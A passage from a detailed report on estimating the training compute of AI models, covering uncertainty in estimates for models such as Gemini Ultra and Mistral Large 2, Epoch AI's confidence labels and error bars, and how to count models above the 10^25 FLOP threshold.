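Comparing the hardware and benchmark estimates would not have exposed the error, because the benchmark method is so imprecise that the agreement ratio is below 1 with either duration. Finding the error required reading the code as well as the text.

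The mismatch doesn't show which duration is correct. Other evidence favours a figure higher than 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. In August 2023, Patel and Nishball forecast in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that Google would exceed GPT-4's pretraining compute fivefold by the end of the year, or about 10^26 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. This evidence is weak because it is a forecast and comes from SemiAnalysis, the firm behind one of the chip counts. In June 2024, the firm published a chart with a lower figure for Ultra, about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

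The notebook's utilisation range may also be too high. With the typical 30–50% instead of 40–60%, a run of three to six months gives 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The reader who found the mismatch estimated 8 × 10^25, assuming 40% utilisation and about four months of training. If the run did last at least three months, about 8 × 10^25 is a better central figure than 5.0 × 10^25. It is 1.6 times as large, which is well within the uncertainty of the original estimate, but it brings the estimate for Ultra much closer to 10^26.

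### Mistral Large 2

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, by combining details of the earlier Mistral Large, details of the training cluster, and benchmark scores. The result is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the earlier model.

Combining three estimates reduces the uncertainty less if their errors are correlated. If each estimate is within a factor of 3, the combined estimate is within a factor of 1.9 when the errors are independent and 2.4 when every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Some correlation is likely here, because if an estimate for Mistral Large 2 starts from the cost-based estimate for Mistral Large, any error in the prices behind the earlier estimate carries over.

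The parameter-token formula provides a separate check, because Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. If all are active, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 28 trillion training tokens, nearly twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in the same year. Training on Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Unless Mistral used an unusually large amount of data or repeated some of it, the combined estimate is probably too high.

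## Stating the uncertainty with confidence labels and error bars

After combining the evidence, an estimator has to state the uncertainty in a form others can use. Epoch AI does this in its database by labeling each model Confident, Likely or Speculative.

### What the labels mean

Each word stands for a 90% interval around the recorded value. Epoch AI writes the widths as ±3x, ±10x and ±31x, where the sign means multiplying and dividing by that number. The widths are half an order of magnitude, one, and one and a half, so the 3 and the 31 are rounded from 3.2 and 31.6. For a central estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the labels mean:

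| Label | Uncertainty factor | Standard deviation (log10 units) | 90% interval (FLOP) | Factor that covers half of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 0.29 | 6.7 × 10^24 to 6.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 |
| Likely | 10 | 0.61 | 2.0 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.6 |
| Speculative | 31 | 0.91 | 6.5 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^26 | 4.1 |

The standard deviations and the last column assume a log-normal distribution, which Epoch AI does not specify. On that assumption, even a Speculative estimate should be within a factor of about 4 of the true value half the time, though the top of its interval is almost a thousand times the bottom.

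The labels are older than these numbers. Epoch AI's database began as the dataset that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* to measure growth in training compute. They expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about 2, because two methods had differed by about that much on a few papers. When they fitted trends, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, drawn uniformly on a log scale, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.17 orders of magnitude. They therefore treated all their estimates as more precise than an entry labelled Confident is today.

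Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an earlier version of the documentation, defined the same three words without numbers. An entry was Confident if the developers or other sources had reported all the inputs and Epoch AI made no significant assumptions. It was Likely if Epoch AI had most of the key information but had to assume inputs such as dataset size or duration, and Speculative if the estimate used several assumptions that could be wrong. The column for these labels was called "Epistemic status" until October 2023.

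Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists the switch to 90% intervals under 19 June 2024. It records the new definition but no review of existing labels. A label in an older copy of the data describes how much the estimator had to assume, so converting it to a standard deviation is a guess.

A description of the labels can also leave out the 90%. The questions and answers in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describe Confident records as "accurate within a factor of 3x", Likely ones within a factor of 10 and Speculative ones within a factor of 30. Someone who reads only that page will take these factors for hard limits, although one value in ten should lie outside them.

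### How an entry gets its label

If the developer reports the compute, the parameters and the dataset size, the entry is Confident. It is also Confident if Epoch AI can calculate a figure without assuming anything, for example from the chip type, number of chips, training time, number format and utilisation. When something is missing, the label depends on how far off the assumption could be. The documentation gives three cases:

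- Missing utilisation leaves an estimate Confident, because the typical range of 30–50% is narrow.
- MedBERT is an example of ambiguity that can move an estimate to Likely, because the missing details of its number format and chip use could change the result by a factor of 4.
- GPT-4 is Speculative, because the estimate depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and duration.

Whether the MedBERT estimate qualifies for the Confident label depends on where in the range the recorded value lies. If the estimator picks the high or low extreme, the truth could be a factor of 4 away, which is too far for that label. The geometric mean of the two extremes would be at most a factor of 2 from either. Combining this with a factor of 1.3 for utilisation gives 2.1, which would qualify as Confident.

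If the reports about GPT-4 are accurate, the estimate could easily be within a factor of 3. Its label gives a much wider interval to allow for the possibility that the reports are wrong. A mixture of distributions would express this better, because it would keep most of the probability near the reported figures.

More recent definitions depend more on the source of the inputs. Our World in Data's chart page *Notable AI models* reproduces Epoch AI's description of the labels as of late 2026. An estimate is Confident if, for example, a developer states in a technical paper that it used 30,000 H100s for 45 days. That would be 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 39% utilisation of the 16-bit peak, and even a switch to 8-bit numbers would only double it. An estimate is Likely if it uses the same method but less reliable inputs, such as a detailed leak, an engineer's remarks on a podcast or the size of a data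 centre. Speculative estimates are best guesses, based for instance on the compute of models with similar capabilities.

The two sets of rules can conflict. If the second-hand reports about GPT-4 count as a detailed leak, its estimate should be Likely. An estimate from benchmark scores would be Speculative by the newer rules, with a factor of 31, although the leave-one-out test supports a factor of about 5 for models similar to the reference models. For a new estimate, it is safer to calculate the uncertainty factor from the error budget, choose the narrowest label that covers it, and go one label wider if there is a real chance that a source is wrong. The 10,000-chip run with a factor of 1.9 would then be Confident, and a benchmark-based estimate with a factor of 5 would be Likely.

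### What a label hides

A single label covers the training compute, parameter count and dataset size. It describes the most uncertain of the three, ignoring blank entries. Suppose a developer reports its compute exactly but does not disclose how much data it used. If Epoch AI leaves the dataset size blank, the model is labeled Confident. If someone adds a rough guess at the dataset size, the label may drop to Likely, even though the compute figure is the same.

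This is probably uncommon because, according to Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, compute is typically the most uncertain of the three. The same document shows that a label need not refer to compute. In June 2025, 365 of the 368 biology models had an entry in the confidence column, but only 147 had a compute estimate. The column also allows Unknown, Wrong (for known errors awaiting correction) and Unverified.

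The Confident label can apply both to a number the developer published and to an outsider's estimate that might be three times too high. To tell them apart, the reader needs a separate column that gives the estimation method: Reported, Operation counting, Hardware, Cost or Benchmarks.

Nobody reported the training compute of DNABERT, a model trained on human DNA, so Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. It calculated 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP from 25 days on eight chips, assuming 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, and 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP from the number of parameters and training steps. It recorded the geometric mean, 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, with the label Confident. The label is reasonable because the two results differ by a factor of 1.7, but the two calculations and the two assumptions appear only in the notes.

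Labels are also coarse. An estimate with an uncertainty factor of 4 is too uncertain for the Confident label, so it is labeled Likely, which widens its interval from a factor of 4 to a factor of 10. If the original factor was right, the wider interval contains the true value more than 99% of the time.

Confidence labels imply symmetric error bars even when the evidence is one-sided. The recorded figure for Inflection-2.5, 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, is a minimum, since Epoch AI assumed that the model used at least as much compute as its predecessor. Any symmetric interval around that figure puts half the probability below the minimum. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI lists 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and labels it Speculative, but its note gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. That range extends a factor of 3 below the listed figure but only a factor of 1.3 above it. A symmetric factor of 31 would give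 an interval from 4.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^27, whose upper end is 23 times the top of the range in the note.

### A second set of words

The figure for Claude Opus 4 comes from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which uses the labels High-precision, Low-precision and Speculative instead of the database's labels. Epoch AI does not define these labels in the list, and neither the list nor the database documentation shows how they correspond to the database's labels.

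The list's High-precision and Low-precision labels don't correspond exactly to Confident and Likely in the documentation, since GPT-4's estimate is Low-precision in the list but Speculative in the documentation. The estimation method doesn't determine the precision label. Epoch AI estimated the compute of both Nemotron-4 340B and Aramco Metabrain AI from parameters and data, but the first estimate is High-precision and the second is Low-precision.

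The list seems to use the label "Speculative" in a special way. Of the 33 models, nine are High-precision, 14 Low-precision and ten Speculative. Eight of the ten Speculative models have no central figure, only a judgement that they probably exceed 10^25 FLOP. For those eight, the label describes doubt about whether the model exceeds that threshold, and a factor of 31 can't be applied without a central figure. Anyone who needs an interval for a model on this list can look up its database entry or build an error budget from the note.

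### Drawing and reading error bars

An error bar shows the interval directly. On a log axis, a symmetric uncertainty factor gives a bar that extends equally far above and below the point. The bar extends 0.48 orders of magnitude each way for Confident, 1 for Likely and 1.49 for Speculative.

Many plotting programs take error bars as amounts to add to and subtract from the estimate, and these two amounts differ. For a Confident estimate of 2 × 10^25, the upper error is 4 × 10^25 and the lower error is 1.3 × 10^25. Entering 4 × 10^25 for both would put the lower end at −2 × 10^25, which a log axis can't show. Errors stated as percentages can also produce a negative lower end. Wang and colleagues sort their carbon emissions estimates into three tiers, with errors of ±5–15%, ±40–70% and ±90–150%. The widest tier applies when even the compute is only a proxy based on the parameter count. In that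 tier, an error of −120% would make the emissions from training negative.

The point should be the median. The arithmetic mean is only about 25% higher than the median for a Confident estimate, but it is 2.7 times the median for Likely and 8.8 times for Speculative. A Speculative estimate with a median of 2 × 10^25 has a mean of 1.8 × 10^26, almost two-thirds of the way from the median to the top of its bar. The mean is the right quantity for adding up the expected compute of many models, but for Speculative entries it depends heavily on the far upper tail, which a 90% interval doesn't describe.

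A caption has to state what the error bars cover. For the same Confident estimate, a bar of one standard deviation extends a factor of 1.9 each way, a 90% bar a factor of 3, and a 95% bar a factor of 3.7. Sevilla and colleagues give 95% intervals for their trends, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives 90% intervals.

Readers can easily miss a real difference in compute between two models when their error bars overlap. The 90% bars of two Confident estimates overlap until the estimates are a factor of 9 apart. But if the errors are independent, a factor of 4.7 is enough to be 95% sure that the model with the higher estimate used more compute.

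If the evidence supports only a lower limit, as for Sora, the chart should show a short line at the limit with an arrow pointing up, instead of a point. If the evidence supports a lopsided range, as for Claude Opus 4, the parts of the error bar above and below the point should have different lengths.

Epoch AI's charts mark Speculative models with a small question mark. It explains that some of these numbers come from leaks, benchmark scores or partial information about hardware, and others from vague statements by the developer, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points. "Trillions" could mean 2 trillion or 20 trillion, which is already a factor of 3.2 either side of the geometric mean. The question mark is a useful warning, but Likely models don't get one, so a reader can't tell a point that may be off by a factor of 10 from one that the developer reported.

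The number of digits also implies a level of precision. A figure of 2.13 × 10^25 looks accurate to about a quarter of a per cent. Rounding to two significant digits changes a number by at most about 5%, which is negligible beside an uncertainty of a factor of 3. Rounding to one digit can change it by up to a factor of 1.5, which is tolerable for a Speculative estimate but not for a Confident one. The working should keep more digits to help others trace where a number came from.

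Wang and colleagues' rule is to give at most two significant digits for total emissions and one for the uncertainty. Their own total, 6.0 × 10^4 ± 2.4 × 10^4 tonnes, has one digit too many in the uncertainty. Epoch AI's separate dataset of GPU clusters, the large groups of chips that developers train on, contains a worse example. It lists the cost of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as $620,445,966.19, which is a reported $600 million adjusted for inflation. An estimate based on the chips comes to $967,488,702.64. Both figures are given to the cent, although they differ by a factor of 1.6.

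### When the label disappears

Confidence labels often get lost when someone else reuses the data. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) took its numbers from Epoch AI and described them as estimates from the AI literature, "albeit with some uncertainty". That phrase is applied both to a number the developer published and to one that could be wrong by a factor of 31.

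The site's newer page is better because it reproduces the label definitions and colours each model in its chart by whether the developer reported the compute or Epoch AI estimated it. Our World in Data counts a model as reported if "Reported" is one of its methods and as estimated otherwise, including a few models with no recorded method. The colours still do not show which estimates are good and which are poor.

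Dropping the confidence label from an estimate does the most harm when someone compares two models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok-3 in February 2025 with 4.6 × 10^26. That is a 22-fold increase in 23 months, or growth of 5.0 times a year, which agrees closely with Epoch AI's figure for frontier language models. With error bars of a factor of 31 for GPT-4 and an assumed factor of 3 for Grok-3, the 90% interval for the growth rate runs from 0.8 to 33 times a year, so these two estimates alone don't rule out a fall in compute.

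A trend line through many models is much more robust, because independent errors partly cancel. If models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the noise that Sevilla and colleagues added would increase the scatter by 1.5%. Giving every estimate the uncertainty of a Speculative label would increase it by 35%. Trends through a few frontier models are less certain. For the 16 large-scale models in their data, Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled every 9.9 months, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months.

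Treating errors as random noise does not account for an error that changes over time. If developers gradually switched to 8-bit training over five years while estimators kept assuming 16-bit speeds at the same utilisation, the newest estimates would be too low by a factor of 2. True growth of 5 times a year would then appear to be 4.4 times a year, and more data with the same error would not correct it.

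Some analysts avoid wide error bars by leaving out uncertain entries, which can bias the result. Keeping only the models with High-precision estimates in Epoch AI's list would leave nine of the 33, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A trend fitted to those nine would describe the developers that disclose more.

### Are the intervals calibrated?

A set of 90% intervals is calibrated if about nine in ten contain the true value. One could test this directly by finding models whose developers disclosed the compute after someone had published an estimate, then counting how often the interval contained the disclosed value. Nobody appears to have done this systematically. Epoch AI's documentation explains how to choose a label but doesn't report a success rate.

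Few compute estimates can be checked against a figure the developer later discloses. Developers that disclose their compute usually do so at release, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, so there is no earlier estimate to test. Developers that withhold the figure at release seldom publish it later, and those that do may not be typical of the rest.

The closest substitute is the leave-one-out test of benchmark-based estimates. Five of the seven were within a factor of 3 of the truth and all seven were within a factor of 10, so Likely would have been a safe label but Confident would not. But Epoch AI ran the test on models whose compute was already public, so it can't show how well the method works on a secretive developer's newest model.

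Pilz and colleagues estimated the power needs of AI supercomputers from the type and number of chips and compared the results with figures that owners had reported. The correlation was 0.97, but correlation doesn't measure calibration. Estimates that were all exactly double the reported figures would have a correlation of 1. The systems also vary greatly in size, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. If the comparison used logs and the systems' power needs had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, a correlation of 0.97 would be compatible with an uncertainty factor of 2.5. Owners had reported power for only 15% of the systems, so the check leaves out most of the dataset.

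Sevilla and colleagues noted that they had received few corrections since publishing their data. This is weak evidence that their estimates for closed models are accurate, because the people who could correct them work for companies that have chosen not to disclose the numbers.

Based on this evidence, I think the Confident intervals are too wide for most entries and the accuracy of the Speculative ones is unknown.

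The methods agree closely for well-documented models, differing by a factor of 1.4 on average in the comparison by Erben and colleagues. Many figures labeled Confident come directly from developers.

Those reported figures could also make the estimates look more accurate than they are. If half of all Confident entries are reported and correct, the other half could miss the true value one time in five and the label would still be right 90% of the time overall. A useful test would therefore separate estimates from reported figures and include a fair number of cases. If the intervals contained the truth only 70% of the time, there would still be a 15% chance that at least nine out of ten contained it. With 20 cases, the chance that at least 18 contained it falls to about 4%.

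### Labels for GPU clusters

The Certainty column in Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters gives Epoch AI's judgement of how likely each cluster is to exist in roughly the form described. "Likely" in this column means that the cluster probably exists, whereas the same confidence label in the model database means that the compute estimate has an uncertainty of a factor of 10.

The difference is clearest for the entry "Meta $200B Campus Rumor", labelled Unlikely. Epoch AI calculated its computing speed very roughly from a rumoured power capacity of 5 to 7 gigawatts and a guessed completion date of 2030. The power range is narrow, within a factor of 1.2 of its midpoint. The larger doubt is whether Meta will build the campus at all, which an error bar on the speed can't show.

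In practice the Certainty column mixes both kinds of doubt, because Epoch AI also lowers the certainty when it has to fill in missing details, such as the chip type of a cluster whose power capacity it knows. Its standard analysis keeps only clusters labelled Confirmed or Likely and drops probable duplicates. Pilz and colleagues used a similar filter to reduce their data for 2019 to 2025 from 501 systems to 389. The Certainty label does not include an uncertainty factor, so anyone who takes a chip count from this dataset needs to supply one.

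### Labels or full distributions

A full distribution can include information that a confidence label leaves out. It can have two peaks when the number format is unknown, stop at a limit the developer has stated, or give a doubtful source a 20% chance of being right. Readers can also use it to calculate the probability that a model's training compute falls within any range or exceeds a threshold.

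An error bar can take little work to produce. For their cost estimates, Cottier and colleagues simulated the relative error once for each method and type of chip, and scaled the results so that the median was 1. Anyone can multiply that distribution by a model's central estimate to get its error bar. The simulation also gives different error ranges for quantities that would share a single confidence label. For models trained on graphics chips, the estimated purchase cost of the hardware is accurate within a factor of 2, compared with 3 or 4 for the cost of the training run, partly because the number of chip-hours is uncertain by a factor of 3.

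Confidence labels are quick to assign and hard to over-interpret. Epoch AI tracks more than 3,700 models, and for most of them nobody will need the shape of the estimate's distribution. If the estimator guessed the input ranges, a simulation with 50,000 random draws can also make the result look like a measurement, but the draws do not make the ranges more accurate.

Giving a lower and an upper bound is a good compromise, since two numbers are enough to show a lopsided interval. In the March 2026 copy of Epoch AI's data on DataHub, a site that republishes datasets, the files for all models and for frontier models already have columns for both bounds alongside the confidence label. For a model that matters to a decision, the entry should give the median, the 5th and 95th percentiles, the estimation method and the training stages included.

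## Counting the models above a threshold

Regulators and researchers often want to know how many models exceed a compute threshold, rather than how much compute any one model used. Independent errors partly cancel in a count, as they do in a trend line. But a count also depends on how many estimates lie close to the threshold, which models the researcher found, and how they define a separate model.

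### Epoch AI's list of 33 models

Epoch AI has the most detailed count of models above 10^25 FLOP, covering releases up to mid-2025. It judged 33 models to be above the threshold. It believes another 22 are below the threshold but can't confidently rule them out. For some of these 22, the interval around the estimate overlaps the threshold. Others have no estimate, but they rank high enough on leaderboards, and their developers have enough hardware, for a training run of that size to be possible.

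To find models that might have used at least 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed all recent releases from seven developers with enough chips for a large training run: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked other developers more briefly. It also searched benchmarks and leaderboards for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models it puts at or above the threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra). For Chinese models, it used two Chinese leaderboards and checked every model that outscored models just under the threshold. Finally, it checked the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, which hosts model weights.

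A search by score can miss a model that used a lot of compute but performed badly. It also doesn't work for image and video models, which have no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI compared video models with Meta's Movie Gen, as described earlier for Sora, and image models with Stable Diffusion 3, which used less than 10^23 FLOP. It concluded that three video models were probably above the threshold and that no image models were. It found no audio, biology or game-playing models at that scale either.

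The list's precision labels divide the 33 models as follows:

| Label | Models | With a compute figure | Figure at or below 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Low-precision | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Speculative | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 25 | 14 |

The eight models without a figure all come from OpenAI and Google. Fourteen of the other 25 are within a factor of 3 of the threshold, so an error within the Confident label's range could put any of them at or below it. Five are within 10% of the threshold: Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10^25, and Pangu Ultra, Mistral Large and Aramco Metabrain AI at 1.1 × 10^25.

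### How old the count is

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's page still showed 33 models. That is a count for mid-2025, because the page omits later models such as Grok 4. In September 2026, Epoch AI described Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. There doesn't seem to be a newer itemised count.

The underlying data are more recent. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview of its research, dates the latest update to the model database to 24 November 2026. Anyone can download the database as a spreadsheet file, which Epoch AI updates daily, and count the models again. Filtering for compute above 10^25 FLOP will miss models without a compute figure, as will counting points on Epoch AI's charts, which show only models with an estimate. The copy of the frontier-model file on DataHub has two extra columns that help with this, "Estimated over 1e25 FLOP" and "Maybe over 1e25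 FLOP".

Counting the lines in the file overstates the number of models. DataHub lists about 21,600 rows for the full database, while Epoch AI reports just over 3,700 models. The gap is probably because many entries have long notes with line breaks, which a line count treats as new rows.

The EU may eventually provide an official count, because *Article 52* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The list would cover only models subject to the Act, so it would differ from a count of all models above 10^25 FLOP.

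### From estimates to an expected count

A plain count treats a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP the same as one at 4.6 × 10^26, although the first could easily be below the threshold. It is better to give each model a probability of being above it. If C is the central estimate, T the threshold and F the uncertainty factor, and the distribution is log-normal, then:

s = log F ÷ 1.645

P(above T) = Φ((log C − log T) ÷ s)

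Here s is the standard deviation in base-10 logs, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. Spreadsheets have a function for it. These four models from the list show how the probability depends on both the estimate and its error:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Assumed uncertainty factor | Standard deviations above threshold | Probability of exceeding 10^25 |
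|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 | 2.0 | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10 | 0.53 | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5 | 0.48 | 68% |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 | 0.14 | 56% |

The factor of 3 for Llama 3.1 405B is far too wide, since Meta disclosed every input to the formula. With a realistic factor of 1.1, the probability that the model is above the threshold is practically 100%. Pangu Ultra's estimate also comes from its parameters and data. If it is accurate within a factor of 1.2, that model's probability rises from 56% to 81%.

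GPT-4's probability of exceeding the threshold depends mainly on how far the second-hand reports can be trusted. An uncertainty factor of 3 would give 87%, and the factor of 31 that the database documentation gives for GPT-4's Speculative label would give 64%. The estimate for Claude 3 Opus comes from benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's leave-one-out test, this method overestimated compute by a factor of 1.4 on average (the geometric mean of the seven ratios). Correcting for that would lower the probability from 68% to 54%, though the test is too small to support a precise correction.

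When an estimate lies exactly on the threshold, as it does for Inflection-2, the probability that the model is above the threshold is 50%, however small the error is. For Inflection-2.5, 50% is too low because its figure is a minimum.

The expected count is the sum of each model's probability of being above the threshold. For the 25 models with figures, I assume uncertainty factors of 3 for High-precision, 10 for Low-precision and 31 for Speculative. The list's labels match the database's only roughly. The sum is 19.0. With factors of 1.5 and 5 for the first two labels, it would be 20.4, so the expected count isn't very sensitive to this choice.

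That sum is lower than 25 because it covers only models already on the list, which can lower the count but not raise it. Models estimated to be below the threshold have to be included too, since some of them belong above it. The probabilities for the other two groups are a matter of judgement. If each of the eight models without a figure has an 80% chance of exceeding 10^25 FLOP, and each of the 22 doubtful ones has a 20% chance, the two groups add 6.4 and 4.4 to the sum. The total is then about 30, close to Epoch AI's 33. With probabilities of 70–95% for the eight and 10–35% for the 22, the total ranges from 27 to 34.

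This sum is right even if the errors aren't independent, but the interval around it depends heavily on whether they are. With independent errors, the variance of the count is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all the models, where p is each model's probability. Here the variance is 8.7 and the standard deviation is 3.0, which gives a 90% interval of about 25 to 35.

A simulation can handle more complicated cases. In each round, the program counts how many of its drawn values exceed the threshold. For a model without a figure, it draws a yes or a no with the chosen probability. For Inflection-2.5, it can discard any draw lower than the one for Inflection-2.

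### Errors that all the estimates share

If every estimate is wrong by the same factor, nothing cancels. The effect on the count depends on how quickly the number of models falls as the threshold rises. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a projection from May of that year, reports at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. With 33 above 10^25, a threshold 100 times higher leaves about a tenth as many models. The count therefore falls roughly with the square root of the threshold:

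N(above T) ∝ T^(−a), with a = log(324 ÷ 33) ÷ log(100) ≈ 0.5

If every estimate is half the true value, the true number of models above 10^25 equals the number of estimates above 5 × 10^24. That is 47 instead of 33, or about √2 times as many. If every estimate is twice the true value, the count falls to 23.

Halving all 25 figures on the list tests the second case directly. It leaves 16 models above the threshold, a fall of 36%, compared with 29% under the square-root rule. But five of the nine models that drop out have a reported compute figure or an estimate based on parameters and data, and those methods are unlikely to share an error that large with the rest. If only the other estimates are halved, four models drop out.

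Some shared errors are easy to identify. Seven of the 25 figures come from benchmark scores alone and depend on the same fitted curves. If those curves give results 2.2 times too high, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro fall below 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4 Turbo is exactly on it. The GPT-4 estimate also affects other entries, because Epoch AI supports its figure for Claude 3 Opus by noting that the model used about as much compute as GPT-4, and its reasoning about the Claude 4 models starts from a similar comparison.

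If the estimates for all the models, including the 30 without figures in the calculation above, share an error with an uncertainty factor of 2, the 90% interval for the count widens from 25–35 to roughly 20–39, even though each estimate's total error is unchanged.

Errors in the compute estimates affect the count more at a higher threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a compute threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On Epoch AI's list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have figures above 10^26. If all the figures are too low by a factor of 2, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth are also above 10^26, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude Sonnet 4 are exactly at it. This error would at least double the count at 10^26,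 compared with a 40% change at 10^25.

Erben and colleagues also describe a threshold that moves with the frontier, for example one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. An error shared by all the estimates does not change the count, because it moves the threshold and the models together. But an error in the estimate for the largest run alone can change it. With Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25, and six models on the list would be above it. If Grok-3 used only 3.2 × 10^26, the lower limit implied by xAI's statements, 11 models would be above it.

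### Why noise inflates a count

Independent errors move some models up across the threshold and others down. If more models are below the threshold than above it, more cross upwards, and the count comes out too high.

If a = 0.5 and there are 100 models above 10^25 FLOP, there would be about 216 between 10^24 and 10^25, and more below 10^24. If every estimate has an uncertainty factor of 10, about 19 of the 100 models would have estimates below the threshold, and about 47 smaller models would have estimates above it. Counting the estimates above the threshold would therefore give about 128 models instead of 100.

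The general formula follows from the power law. An error of e on the log scale has the same effect on a model's classification as lowering the log of the threshold by e, which multiplies the count by 10^(a × e). Averaging this over normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of s gives:

inflation = exp((a × ln 10 × s)² ÷ 2)

For a = 0.5, the results are:

| Uncertainty factor | s | Inflation |
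|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| 31 | 0.91 | 1.72 |

The formula is for a mechanical count of noisy estimates, so dividing Epoch AI's 33 by 1.28 to get 26 would be a mistake. Epoch AI examined its candidates individually, used evidence such as each developer's hardware, and had precise figures for several. A parameter-token estimate with disclosed inputs has so little noise that it needs almost no correction.

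Whether an expected count needs the correction depends on what the intervals mean. If an interval shows where the true value probably lies, given all the information available, including how rare very large models are, the sum of the probabilities needs no correction. If it shows only how far the method's estimates tend to be from the true value, the sum adds the noise a second time. In the power-law example, that sum would give an expected count of 163 instead of 100.

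The remedy in the second case is to lower each estimate before calculating its probability. On the log scale the shift is a × ln 10 × s², which means dividing the estimate by 1.25 for an uncertainty factor of 3 and by 2.7 for a factor of 10. This correction would be wrong for GPT-4, because it treats GPT-4 as a random pick from all large models. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model and among the most capable of its time, so smaller models are a poor guide to its size. Applying the correction would cut its probability of exceeding 10^25 FLOP from 70% to 43%.

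The power law also has to hold over the range that the errors cover, and it gets steeper near the frontier. Summing probabilities for the same 25 models at 10^26 FLOP gives 4.4, even after setting Claude 3.7 Sonnet to zero because Anthropic ruled it out. Only two models have central estimates above that level. Half of the 4.4 comes from the upper tails of Low-precision models. GPT-4, for example, gets a 13% chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP, which few people familiar with the reports about its hardware would accept. At a threshold this close to the largest known runs, an error budget for each candidate is better than relying on precision labels.

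### Missing models and variants

A count can only include models that somebody knows about, and the number of uncertain cases has been large. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP by April 2024 and another 86 that might be above it but lacked confirmed training details. By October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) had 127 known models and 94 unconfirmed ones. At 10^25 FLOP, counting all 22 uncertain models would raise the total by two-thirds, from 33 to 55, which is more than either a shared error of a factor of 2 or random errors of a factor of 10 would add.

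Even counts for a past year vary. Rahman and colleagues put the number of models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 at 11 in their summary but at 2 later in the text, and Epoch AI later gave 5. Some of these may be running totals and others counts for a single year.

Rahman and colleagues searched in 15 languages besides English and found many unfamiliar models through the Chinese search engine Baidu. They still expected to miss some, because companies that sell software to other businesses often don't describe their models, and AI developers sometimes keep a large model secret. It can also be unclear whether a product uses its own model or someone else's.

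Counting only well-known models greatly reduces the total at lower thresholds. Of the 324 models known to be above 10^23 FLOP, only 156 met Epoch AI's criteria for a notable model, such as high training cost, many citations or wide use. Only 84 of those, about a quarter of the 324, had a specific compute estimate. The gap is much smaller near the frontier, because a very large model usually qualifies as notable on cost alone.

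The count also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch AI's list doesn't separately count releases built on a model that already exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so all the fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B count as one. But it includes o1 and o3 as two models, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, applying the rule strictly would reduce the count to 31. The list also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which a count of released models would leave out because Meta was still training it at the time.

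Counting variants separately could change the total far more. If developers had released two substantial variants of each model on the list, including them would raise the count to 99. When two counts differ, it makes sense to check how each one treats variants before looking for errors in the compute estimates.

### Projections to 2030

Three studies from 2025 project how many models will exceed a threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts from the total supply of compute. It fits its model to 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, leaving out 2024 because new releases take months to appear there.

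They first project the total compute used for AI. Past data on training compute suggest growth of 6.3 times a year, and a separate forecast of chip production and use suggests 3.4. They give the second figure three times the weight of the first, for a weighted average of 4.1. They then assume that 40% of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, running models and other uses.

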